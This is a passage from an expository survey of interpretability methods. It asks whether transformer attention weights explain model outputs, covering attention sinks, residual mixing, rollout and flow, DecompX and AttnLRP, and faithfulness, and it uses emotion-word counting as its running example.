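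Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector, while the weights showed almost no relationship with frequency (0.06). Without special markers, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. A word like "devastated" is much rarer than "the", so in BERT at least, a ranking by weight probably understates what emotion words contribute. That error would make it harder for researchers who count emotion words to find the result they are hoping for.

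Kobayashi and colleagues also compared both measures with word pairs marked by people. They trained a transformer to translate from German to English and, for each English word, picked the German word with the highest weight or the term with the largest norm. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with norms. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 and 60.4 percent. Norms matched the marked pairs better, but those pairs show which words correspond in meaning, and a model could in principle use other information to translate a word.

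Another result from the same experiment is a reason to be careful about equating a contribution's size with its importance. The earlier error rates come from pairing the German word with the English word the model has just read. When the researchers paired it with the next English word instead, the layer with the largest contributions had an error rate of 83.0 percent, much worse than the average layer. They had no explanation for this.

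In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the value vectors of five current text-generating models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times the median length in the same head. All the other tokens in a head had value vectors of nearly the same length. By this measure, the first row of the example is realistic, but the nearly sevenfold difference between "the" and "devastated" is extreme.

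If that is right, the third premise is closer to true than the example suggests. Within a single head, ranking the tokens after the first by weight should come close to ranking them by the length of their contributions. This argument has a gap, though, because Mudarisov and colleagues measured the value vectors before $W_O^{(h)}$ transformed them, and that matrix can stretch some directions more than others. Kobayashi and colleagues measured them afterwards.

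### A large vector can leave the answer unchanged

Even when accurate, the length of a token's vector measures only how much the token changes the head's output. Most people who list attended tokens want to know which tokens changed the model's answer, and that also depends on the vector's direction.

Before softmax turns them into probabilities, the model's scores for the possible next tokens are called logits. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has its own row $w_t$ in the output matrix $W_U$, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the final running vector after normalization. Direct logit attribution applies the same calculation to a single part of the running vector:

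$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(c)=w_t\cdot\mathrm{LN}_{\text{cached}}(c)$$

Here $c$ is the part being decoded, such as the output of one head, and "cached" means that the normalization uses the scale computed from the complete vector. This method decodes one addition to the residual stream, whereas the logit lens decodes the whole stream at some layer. Because a head's output is a sum over tokens, $c$ can also be the term for a single token, $A_{ij}^{(h)}f_j^{(h)}$.

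Continuing the example and ignoring normalization, suppose the row for "sorry" has length 5. "Devastated" added a vector of length 0.20, so it changes the logit of "sorry" by 0.20 × 5 = 1, multiplied by the cosine similarity between the vector and the row. With a cosine of 0.5, the logit rises by 0.5. With a cosine of 0, it doesn't change, and with a cosine of −0.5, it falls by 0.5. "The" added a vector of length 0.06, but if its cosine is 0.9, it raises the logit by 0.27. So "the" could raise the logit of "sorry" while "devastated" lowers it, even though "devastated" added the longer vector.

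A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability either, because softmax makes each probability depend on all the logits. Suppose "devastated" raises the logit of "sorry" by 0.5 and that of "glad" by 0.9. The ratio of the probability of "sorry" to that of "glad" is then multiplied by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. A token that raised every logit equally would change no probabilities. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a token raised or lowered the probability of the answer.

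Direct logit attribution also has errors, because the normalization divides by a measure of the whole vector's size, and removing one part therefore changes the scale of everything else. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final running vector, normalized again, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the estimate from direct logit attribution. Over 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49 percent of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without this normalization. GPT-2 Small is a small model from 2019, so the error may be larger or smaller in other models, but direct logit attribution is an approximation in any model that normalizes, as almost all do.

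Direct logit attribution also covers only the direct path from a component to the output. It misses any effect that a head in layer 10 has through later layers that use what the head wrote. The final layers are easier to study in this respect because they have few indirect paths to the output. In the last layer, only the feed-forward network comes after attention.

### How attention sinks form

The first row of the example stands for an attention sink, and in most current models sinks dominate the attention weights. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80 percent of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

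This happens because the first position can attend only to itself. Its weight is 1, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later positions average several value vectors, and the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1, weighted equally, average to a vector of length 0.71. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the attention output had a length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at position 64.

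The feed-forward networks then amplify the difference. Within two layers, they make the vector at the first position very long and turn it in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Later heads can easily detect this vector because it varies so little, and they give it a high weight. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the amplification in LLaMA-2 to a single neuron. Setting such neurons to zero largely removed the unusual length.

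If this account is correct, it should be possible to create a sink at any position. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created sinks in two ways, neither of which makes a token's meaning more relevant. They changed which positions a token in the middle of a text could attend to, so that it no longer averaged over earlier tokens. They also increased the variance of a token's representation.

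GPT-2 forms attention sinks by a different mechanism. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) showed that the first position's vector is responsible for the sink. Across layers 4 to 11 of 12, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56 percent of their attention on average. That figure hardly changed when the researchers erased the first token's own vector and left only its position vector, but it fell to under 2 percent when they replaced the position vector with that of the second position. Other models form sinks without one or more of the components that GPT-2 uses, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism. They left out GPT-2's last layer because earlier research had found weaker sinks there, which slightly favors looking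 at the last layer alone.

The first token therefore gets its attention for its position. Researchers who see a beginning-of-text marker at the top of their list will probably discard it, but in models that don't use one, the first word of the text takes its place. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker from Llama-3.1-8B's input, the sink weakened only in the first two layers. If a raw message begins with "Devastated", the word could top the list because of its position, not its meaning. Repetition can have a similar effect. Yona and colleagues found that LLaMA-2's first attention layer can't properly distinguish the first token from a long run of one repeated word, and that the repeated words then attract about as much attention as a sink. A distressed person who types the same word over and over might cause this.

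### Why a model might need a sink

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, even when the text contains nothing the head responds to. In that case, the head can put almost all of its attention on a token with a very short value vector and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-text marker. The apostrophe had the longest value vector of those they plotted, and the marker had the shortest. The head therefore makes a large update when the previous token is an apostrophe and close to none when it isn't.

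Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also protect the model as a whole from over-mixing. Each attention layer averages vectors from different positions. After many layers, the vectors could become so similar that the model would have trouble distinguishing the tokens. Heads that attend to a sink change the vectors very little, which slows the mixing. To test this, the researchers made small changes to a text, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. Without the beginning-of-text marker, the change affected the vectors at other positions much more, and the attention maps became smoother. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and both predictions held in their experiments. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80 percent of the heads formed strong sinks, meaning that the first token received more than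 0.3 of their attention on average.

The evidence that models need sinks to limit over-mixing is weaker than the evidence that sinks limit it. Removing the beginning-of-text marker also gives Gemma an input unlike those it was trained on, which could account for part of the disturbance. Mistral-7B seems to work without a sink. When Peng and colleagues removed its marker, the share of heads with a strong sink fell from 87 to 2 percent, and the model's predictions got slightly better. This doesn't refute Barbero and colleagues, because the passages had at most 64 tokens and over-mixing should be a greater danger in long texts.

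### What a sink still contributes

A sink with a short value vector can still contribute a lot to a head's output if its weight is very large. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.80 and a value vector one fifth as long as usual. Its contribution is 0.16 times the length of a usual value vector. If another 99 tokens with value vectors of the usual length share the remaining 0.20 of the attention equally, each contributes only about 0.002. Mudarisov and colleagues sorted heads by the position that most often made the largest contribution, and in some models the most common type was heads where that position was the sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with short value vectors, which have little influence, from those with long ones, which can dominate a head's output at many positions.

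An attention sink's contribution can be large and still explain little about why a model gave one output rather than another. In a text-generating model, the vector at the first position, a common attention sink, can't depend on later tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of input, describes the sink's contribution as a bias shared by all tokens. If a head adds nearly the same vector after a sad message as after a cheerful one, that vector may affect every reply, but it can't account for the difference between the two replies.

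The same paper reports that enriching the sink's representation improves performance, so the first token can evidently do more than absorb attention. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) applies this to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. While the model reads the prompt, the method lets the first token attend to the entire image and text in one layer, and changes nothing else. Later tokens, which attend to the first token anyway, can then pick up information about the prompt from it.

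Compared with asking the model to reason step by step, this raised average accuracy on four sets of questions about images from 77.3 to 78.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 72.6 to 74.3 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains are small and not far outside the variation between runs, but all four vision-language models improved, three of them by more than a percentage point, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Once the sink carried information about the prompt, it also received less attention, and more went to the words and image content.

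The first token could carry information about the prompt only after Zhu and colleagues changed the model's attention. The usual view of sinks therefore still holds for unmodified models of this kind, where high attention to the beginning-of-text marker is not evidence that the model is using the user's words.

Someone counting attended words can easily remove the sink from the list without changing the order of the others. The sink matters more when comparing texts. If it receives 0.80 of the attention in one text and 0.60 in another of the same length, the other tokens in the second text receive twice as much on average, even if no head has a greater preference for emotion words. This is a reason to measure the sink separately, as *From Encoding to Generation* does.

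### How averaging over heads hides a contribution

Everything so far concerns single heads. The usual method averages weights over heads, but the layer itself adds up vectors, so the contribution of token $j$ to the whole layer's attention output is

$$\left\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_{ij}^{(h)}f_j^{(h)}\right\rVert$$

Each head has its own value and output matrices, so the same token has a different $f_j^{(h)}$ in every head. Averaging the weights across heads ignores these differences.

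Averaging attention weights across heads can hide a large contribution from a single head. In a layer with 32 heads, suppose "devastated" has a weight of 0.90 in one head and 0.01 in the other 31, for an average of 0.038. If "the" has a weight of 0.05 in every head, it ranks higher. But with the transformed vector lengths from the earlier example, the one attentive head adds a vector of length 1.8 for "devastated", while all 32 heads together add at most 0.48 for "the", and only if their vectors all point the same way.

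A word can also have a high average weight and contribute nothing to the layer's output. For example, two heads could each give "devastated" a weight of 0.5 but add vectors that cancel each other exactly.

Heads differ enough for this to be a practical concern. The most relevant case for final-layer attention comes from Song and colleagues, who removed heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B and found that most made little difference but a few were indispensable. When Mudarisov and colleagues removed heads from Gemma-7B, a single head in the first layer accounted for an extreme failure. The apostrophe head in Gemma-7B is a milder example. It attends to the marker most of the time, so averaging over many positions would also hide what it does.

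None of these experiments compares rankings from averaged weights with rankings from single heads on the same texts. The translation experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues comes closest. It compared the sum of the weights over a layer's heads with the length of the summed vectors, and the summed vectors gave better word pairs. But that comparison changes two things at once, because it adds both the value vectors and the way heads combine. It is still unknown how often averaging hides an important head in practice.

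### What never passes through attention

The residual connection carries everything a position already contained around the attention step. The attention weights don't measure how large that part is, since they sum to 1 whether attention replaces most of the vector or barely changes it.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norm-based measure to include this. They divided the output at each position into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself, and calculated

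$$r_i=\frac{\lVert\text{part from other positions}\rVert}{\lVert\text{part from other positions}\rVert+\lVert\text{part from position }i\rVert}$$

The table gives the average over all layers and tokens, in percent, as they took more of the computation into account.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
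| Also the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Also the normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Measured by attention weights alone, other tokens contributed nearly everything, but the fullest measure puts their contribution at less than a fifth. Some researchers had tried to correct for the residual connection by assuming that it matters as much as attention. That assumption would put the contribution from other tokens at about 49 percent for BERT-base, which is still far too high.

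These averages come from models that read in both directions and, at most positions, only have to reproduce a word they can see. At positions where the researchers hid a word for BERT to guess, the middle and later layers brought in relatively more from the context. A text-generating model always has to predict a word it can't see, so its last position may be more like those hidden-word positions. However, Csordás and colleagues found that the updates from attention became much smaller relative to the running vector in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, so even a token with a weight of 0.9 in a late layer may change that vector only slightly.

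The feed-forward network comes next, and it makes each token's contribution harder to measure. Its input already mixes information from several tokens, and the network can strengthen one part of the mixture and weaken another. It also isn't linear, so processing each token's part separately and adding up the results doesn't generally give the actual output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients for this step in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. The method gradually increases the input from a zero vector to its actual value and adds up each part's effect along the way, so that the effects of all the parts sum to the actual output.

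In BERT and GPT-2, the feed-forward networks changed which tokens contributed most, often by strengthening links between pieces of one word or between words that form an expression. For example, if a model splits "heartbroken" into two tokens, a feed-forward network might strengthen the contribution of one piece to the other, and this would not show up in any attention weight. The residual connection and the normalization after it undid much of the change. In most layers, the residual connection added a vector more than twice as long as the network's output, and the normalization then shrank the few entries through which the network had its effect.

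With these extensions, the norm-based measure covers a complete layer. But it still assigns each contribution to a position, and by that layer the vector at the position of "devastated" may contain much information from other words.

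## Whether a position in a late layer still stands for its word

If the position of "news" took in information from "devastated" in an early layer, a late head that attends to "news" may pick up information about "devastated" instead. Premise 2, that a late position still stands for its word, therefore needs its own evidence.

A small example shows how misleading the final layer's attention weights can be. Suppose the tokens "devastated", "news" and "." pass through a model with two layers and one head per layer. The model predicts the next token from the full stop's position, so only that position's row of attention weights matters in layer 2.

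| Layer and query position | Weight on "devastated" | Weight on "news" | Weight on "." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "devastated" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "news" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "." | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, "." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the final layer, "devastated" gets a weight of only 0.10, the same as "news". But by then the positions hold mixtures. If each vector were simply the weighted average of what its position had attended to, "devastated" could reach the final vector through any of the three positions, and its share would be

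$$0.1\times 1+0.1\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.8=0.80$$

The largest term, 0.64, comes through the full stop, which got most of its information from "devastated" in layer 1. Someone cleaning up a list of attended tokens would probably delete the full stop as meaningless, and so miss the main route by which "devastated" reached the output.

Punctuation seems to carry contextual information in trained models. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that determiners, punctuation and other seemingly minor tokens help language models maintain context. The result held even when the only tokens removed were those GPT-4o considered least relevant.

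### How much of a word is left in BERT

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) noted that many researchers assumed premise 2 without justification, and tested it on BERT-base. Their two measurements at first seem to contradict each other.

The first question was whether a word could still be recovered from the vector at its position. The researchers ran 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each, through the model and trained a linear map to turn each vector back into the input vector at the same position. A token counted as recovered if the result was closer to its own input vector than to any other in the same text. In the last layer, the map recovered 93 percent of the tokens. Without a trained map, the vectors stayed close to their input vectors up to about layer 4, and the recovery rate then fell steadily.

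This is a lenient test, because the map only has to pick the right token out of about 58. BERT's input vectors also encode position, which could help the map find the right token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since earlier research found that BERT loses most of its positional information after layer 3.

The second measurement used gradients to estimate how sensitive each vector was to small changes in every input token, then converted these sensitivities into shares. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12. In the first three layers, a position's own token always had the largest share. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share at 30 percent of the positions.

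The two results are compatible because a vector with hundreds of entries can retain enough of a word to distinguish it from 57 others, even if most of what shaped the vector came from elsewhere. The recovery rate is therefore the wrong figure to rely on when listing attended words. But a share of 10.7 percent isn't negligible, since an even split among 58 tokens would give each about 1.7 percent.

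Small amounts of mixing add up across layers. Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions account for only 18.8 percent of the output of an average attention step in BERT. If a position keeps 81.2 percent of its content at each of twelve layers, it ends up with $0.812^{12}$, or about 8 percent, of its original content. That is close to the 10.7 percent reported above, although the two studies measured different things and the agreement may be partly luck. Current models often have 32 layers or more, so even a smaller amount of mixing per layer could have a large effect.

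Brunner and colleagues found that most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept more of their own content than function words did, which is encouraging for people who study emotion words. The added context also came mostly from the nearest neighbors, although distant tokens gained influence in later layers. So when a list names the wrong word, the right one will often be in the same phrase. This helps a reader who looks at the highlighted passage as a whole, but not someone who counts individual words, because the list could name "news" instead of its neighbor "devastated" and the count would miss an emotion word.

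### What late positions hold in text-generating models

Text-generating models have less need to preserve the word at each position, because they use the last-layer vector there to predict the next token. *TIDE* (2026) describes the standard design as supplying a token's identity once, at the bottom of the network, and then discarding it. It proposes making the identity directly available to every layer. This proposal doesn't measure how much identity is lost, but it indicates that the loss can be a problem for the models themselves.

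*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of the vectors at given positions, a measure of how much information they carry, and found that it was higher in deeper layers. The paper attributes the increase to successive layers adding context. But a vector could gain information about its context without losing information about its original word.

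*Everyone Was Right* (2026) examined what gets added to a word's vector by comparing the same words in two kinds of use, where only the preceding text differed. In six text-generating models, the part of the vector specific to a word in a particular use grew with depth. The preceding context alone explained only a small part of this at the deepest layer, although in one family of small models it explained up to 44 percent at a quarter of the depth. The study estimated the effect of context from the vector at the preceding position, and a more flexible prediction method did not raise the share.

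This supports a weaker version of premise 2. The late vector at "scared" may still represent the word, but as used in that sentence rather than in general. That would justify saying that the model read the vector for "scared", but not treating every occurrence alike. In "I was never scared", the late vector could represent the absence of fear, and a count of emotion words would still include "scared".

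Even the weaker version is doubtful at the last position. *KVComm* (2025) removed or retained the vectors of individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models answered exam questions, and found that the last token's vector mattered most in the later layers. The last token of a prompt is often a full stop or a formatting marker, so its own meaning can hardly explain why its vector matters so much. When the last position attends to itself, it draws on a summary of the prompt, even if the token listed there is a full stop.

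### Attention rollout and attention flow

One response to mixing is to trace the weights back to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to do this using only the attention weights.

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along every route through the layers, as in the example, and adds up the routes. It also accounts for the residual connection, by assuming that each position keeps half of its own vector and takes the other half from attention. If $A^l$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is a table with 1 where a position meets itself and 0 elsewhere, then

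$$\hat A^{l}=0.5\,A^{l}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{L}\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^{1}$$

Each row of $R$ shows how one position's final vector divides among the input tokens.

In the example, the full stop's row in layer 2 becomes (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). The rows of layer 1 become (1, 0, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). The share of "devastated" is now

$$0.05\times 1+0.05\times 0.3+0.90\times 0.4=0.425$$

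That is more than four times its weight in the final layer, but only about half of the 0.80 without the residual connection. The result depends heavily on how much the residual connection is assumed to contribute. If attention supplies a fraction $a$ of each new vector instead of half, the share of "devastated" is $0.9a-0.1a^2$. With $a=0.2$, roughly the value Kobayashi and colleagues measured for BERT, the share drops to 0.176.

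Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and a token's score is the largest total flow that can pass between it and the final position. The route through the full stop has pipes with capacities of 0.90 and 0.40, so it can carry at most 0.40. The other two routes add 0.05 each, which gives "devastated" a score of 0.50. Because the method computes each token's score separately, the scores don't have to sum to 1.

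| How the score is computed | "devastated" | "news" | "." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer weights | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Weights multiplied, no residual connection | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Rollout, half from attention | 0.425 | 0.08 | 0.495 |
| Rollout, one fifth from attention | 0.176 | 0.037 | 0.787 |
| Attention flow, half from attention | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

All four corrected versions rank "devastated" above "news", whereas the final layer ranks the two equally. The versions differ on whether "devastated" or the full stop comes first. "Devastated" comes first only if attention supplies more than about 54 percent of each vector. So tracing corrects a real error, but the accuracy of the corrected number depends on the assumption about the residual connection, and no single value of $a$ is likely to be right for every layer and position.

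To test whether tracing helps, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one input token at a time with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. For each sentence, they then compared the ranking of tokens by this effect with the ranking by attention. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the final layer's attention weights, 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.69 for the first layer's weights alone. The first layer's high score is what we would expect if mixing makes the later layers' weights less informative, because every position in the first layer still stands for its own word.

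On sentiment, the improvement of rollout and flow over the final layer's weights almost vanished. The test compared attention with gradients in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after training it to classify movie reviews. The average correlation was 0.09 for the final layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 on the verb task. The sentiment test used only 100 sentences, and gradients are an imperfect measure. Still, on the task most like counting emotion words, neither method agreed much with an independent estimate of what the model relied on.

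Both methods need further correction for text-generating models. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the scores will be biased toward early tokens, since more positions can attend to them. The example has this problem because "devastated" comes first. The first position can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share that reaches it. If the model had another layer at the bottom with the same weights as layer 1, multiplying without the residual connection would raise the share of "devastated" from 0.80 to 0.936. Any other word in first place would get the same score. Attention sinks make this worse by drawing even more weight to the first position.

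Flow is also slow. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square, so a text ten times as long takes about 10,000 times as long to analyze with flow and 100 times as long with rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

### Methods that include more of the computation

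Rollout and flow ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Later methods account for more of the model, and each requires its own assumptions about how to divide the result.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the attention weights. Their method, ALTI, splits the output of each attention step, including the residual connection and normalization, into one vector per input position. It then measures each vector's distance from the complete output by summing the absolute differences between their entries. Closer vectors get higher scores, and a vector whose distance exceeds the output's own length gets zero. ALTI therefore measures the residual connection's share, which rollout fixes at half.

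ALTI assumes that a token contributes more the closer its vector is to the output. Suppose an output of (4, 0) is the sum of (3, 2) from one token and (1, −2) from another. Their Manhattan distances from the output are 3 and 5. The second token gets a score of zero because its distance exceeds the output's length of 4, even though the output would have been (3, 2) without it. A word like "not" might cancel part of what another word adds in this way. ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward networks.

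Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights alone, recomputes the layer's output, and measures how much the direction of the vector at each position changes. This requires no formula for dividing the output among tokens. But it removes only one token at a time, so if two words supply the same information, removing either may change little. It also covers only one layer at a time and relied on rollout to combine layers, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues consider its clear drawback in *DecompX* (2023).

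Their objection to rollout is that it reduces each vector to a single number before passing it on. A later layer might ignore most of what "news" took from "devastated" and use all of what it took from some other word, but a single number per pair of positions can't show this. DecompX therefore keeps the vectors. It writes the running vector at each position as a sum with one part per input token,

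$$x_i=\sum_{k}x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

and sends all the parts separately through every layer. At the end it applies the classifier to them as well, so every input token gets a positive or negative amount for each possible label, and the amounts add up to the model's score for that label.

The feed-forward networks are hard to split among tokens because they aren't linear. For each entry, DecompX takes the ratio of the nonlinear step's output to its input and multiplies every token's part by it. Suppose one token adds 3 to an entry and another adds −4, and the step turns negative numbers into zero. The total is −1 and the output is 0, so both tokens get a contribution of zero, even though the 3 would have passed through without the second token. DecompX also divides the model's constant terms among the tokens, according to how well each token's part aligns with them.

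Despite these approximations, DecompX did well on BERT. Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens that each method ranked highest in short movie reviews and measured how often the model still classified the reviews correctly. A better ranking should lower accuracy more. Averaged over different amounts of masking, accuracy was 40.8 percent with DecompX, 57.7 percent with ALTI and 64.5 percent with integrated gradients, compared with 92.9 percent for unmasked reviews. Most of the gain depended on including the classifier in the analysis. Without it, a method can show which tokens contributed to the final vector but not which of them affected the decision.

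ALTI and DecompX both treat the attention weights as fixed, but a word can also affect the output by changing where a head attends, even if the head copies nothing from it. AttnLRP (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) accounts for this effect too. It works backward from the score of a chosen output, dividing the score among the inputs of each step until it reaches the tokens. At an attention head, part of the score goes to the queries and keys that produced the weights. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of this approach skipped the feed-forward networks.

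AttnLRP replaces each nonlinear step with a straight-line approximation around the actual input. The result describes the model near that input and may not predict what happens after a large change, such as deleting a word. Softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues assign some of its output to a constant, and that part of the score isn't assigned to any token. They tested the method on models as large as Mixtral 8x7B, so it isn't limited to BERT-style classifiers.

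Attention weights and rollout scores are the same whichever output is being explained. DecompX and AttnLRP can score an input word separately for each possible output, so "devastated" can get one score for "sorry" and another for "glad". For questions about emotion, having separate scores may matter as much as correcting for the mixing of information between positions.

### Emotion words after tracing

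*Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* is the study that most directly compares final-layer attention with traced attention on emotional text. It uses two transformers with six layers of eight heads each, one trained to rate movie reviews on a five-point scale and the other to track how positive or negative people felt as they told stories from their lives. Its tracing method starts with a fixed amount of attention at the top and divides it among the positions below according to the weights, layer by layer, until it reaches the words.

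The paper shows the whole process for one positive review. In the top layer, all heads spread their attention fairly evenly over the tokens. The strongly emotional words stood out only at the bottom, after tracing. Across all the texts, the high-scoring words included "sorry" and "painful" in the reviews and "congratulations" in the stories, but no function words.

If attention in the top layer is usually this even, someone who counted emotion words among the layer's most attended tokens would conclude that the model hardly favored them, while someone who traced the attention would conclude the opposite. A plausible reason is that earlier layers mix information between positions. By the top layer, every position may hold some of the emotional content, so it would matter little which positions a head attends to. But the paper describes the top layer's even attention for a single review and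 reports no average, so the contrast is only an illustration.

The traced scores also depend on strong assumptions. The method deliberately leaves out the residual connection, as in the calculation that gave "devastated" 0.80, so it probably overstates how much moved between positions. It also traces each head back to the head with the same number in the layer below, but the model mixes the outputs of all heads between layers, so head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next. This makes the paper's claims about specialized heads hard to interpret, such as the claim that one head gave 24 percent of its traced attention to very negative words while the others averaged about 15 percent.

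The correlation between traced scores and gradients was 0.80 for the reviews and 0.37 for the stories. Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation of only 0.13 with rollout on movie reviews. The models, the tracing methods and possibly the way of calculating the correlation differed, so it's unclear which of these differences explains the gap between 0.80 and 0.13.

### Where the premise holds well enough

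Premise 2 is most defensible for models such as BERT and RoBERTa, because Kobayashi and colleagues measured little mixing in them. They connect this with the models' training to reproduce visible words. Even in BERT's last two layers, the word itself remained the largest single contributor at about 70 percent of positions. Averaging over many texts, as Zhou and colleagues did for their emoji lists, can also help, because a position that picks up a different neighbor in every tweet adds only noise. Averaging doesn't help when the same two words always appear together.

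Among text-generating models, the clearest evidence that a late-layer position still stands for its word comes from copying. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-8B could reproduce a name when its last position attended to the name only in certain late layers, so the name's position must still have held enough information to identify the name at that depth. They also found that copying fails without attention to the name's context, so the position doesn't hold everything the model needs. By analogy, a late head that attends to "scared" just before the model repeats the word is probably retrieving that word, but the copying experiments can't show whether the position also holds what the model needs to respond to someone's fear without naming it.

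## What attention must do to count as an explanation

Suppose a position in the final layers still represented its original word, and its attention weight matched that word's contribution to the model's output. People could still disagree about whether the weight explains the output, because they use "explanation" in different senses.

Nobody disputes that an attention weight can describe routing. A weight of 0.2 on "scared" sets how much of that position's value vector enters the head's output. A weight might also identify a cause, meaning the reply would have been different if the model hadn't attended to "scared". Or it might give people a reason they accept, as when someone sees "scared" highlighted above a sympathetic reply and thinks the highlight makes sense.

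Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. To illustrate the difference, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model chose its answers.

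Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment can't measure faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model reached its decision wouldn't need an explanation. This rules out much of the usual evidence for lists of attended words. Zhou and colleagues marked the words on their lists that fit each emoji, and *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* compared attention with a lexicon of positive and negative words. Both checks measure plausibility. A list full of emotion words is a very plausible explanation of a reply to an emotional message, so people may accept it without asking whether it is faithful.

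### Agreement with other measures of importance

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) makes the best-known argument against the faithfulness of attention weights. If the weights faithfully explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace found that neither condition held consistently.

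They mostly tested bidirectional LSTMs with a single attention layer, a common design before transformers replaced it. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each word can hold information from the whole text. The attention layer computes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model predicts from that average. This setting should favor attention as an explanation, because there is only one set of weights to examine and everything the model uses to predict passes through the attention layer.

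The tasks included classifying movie reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about short texts, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by the gradient of the prediction, and by how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

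The table gives the average agreement between attention and the other measures on some of the tasks. Where an entry is a range, it covers the figures for the two classes.

| Task | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: leaving out words | Word-by-word model: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
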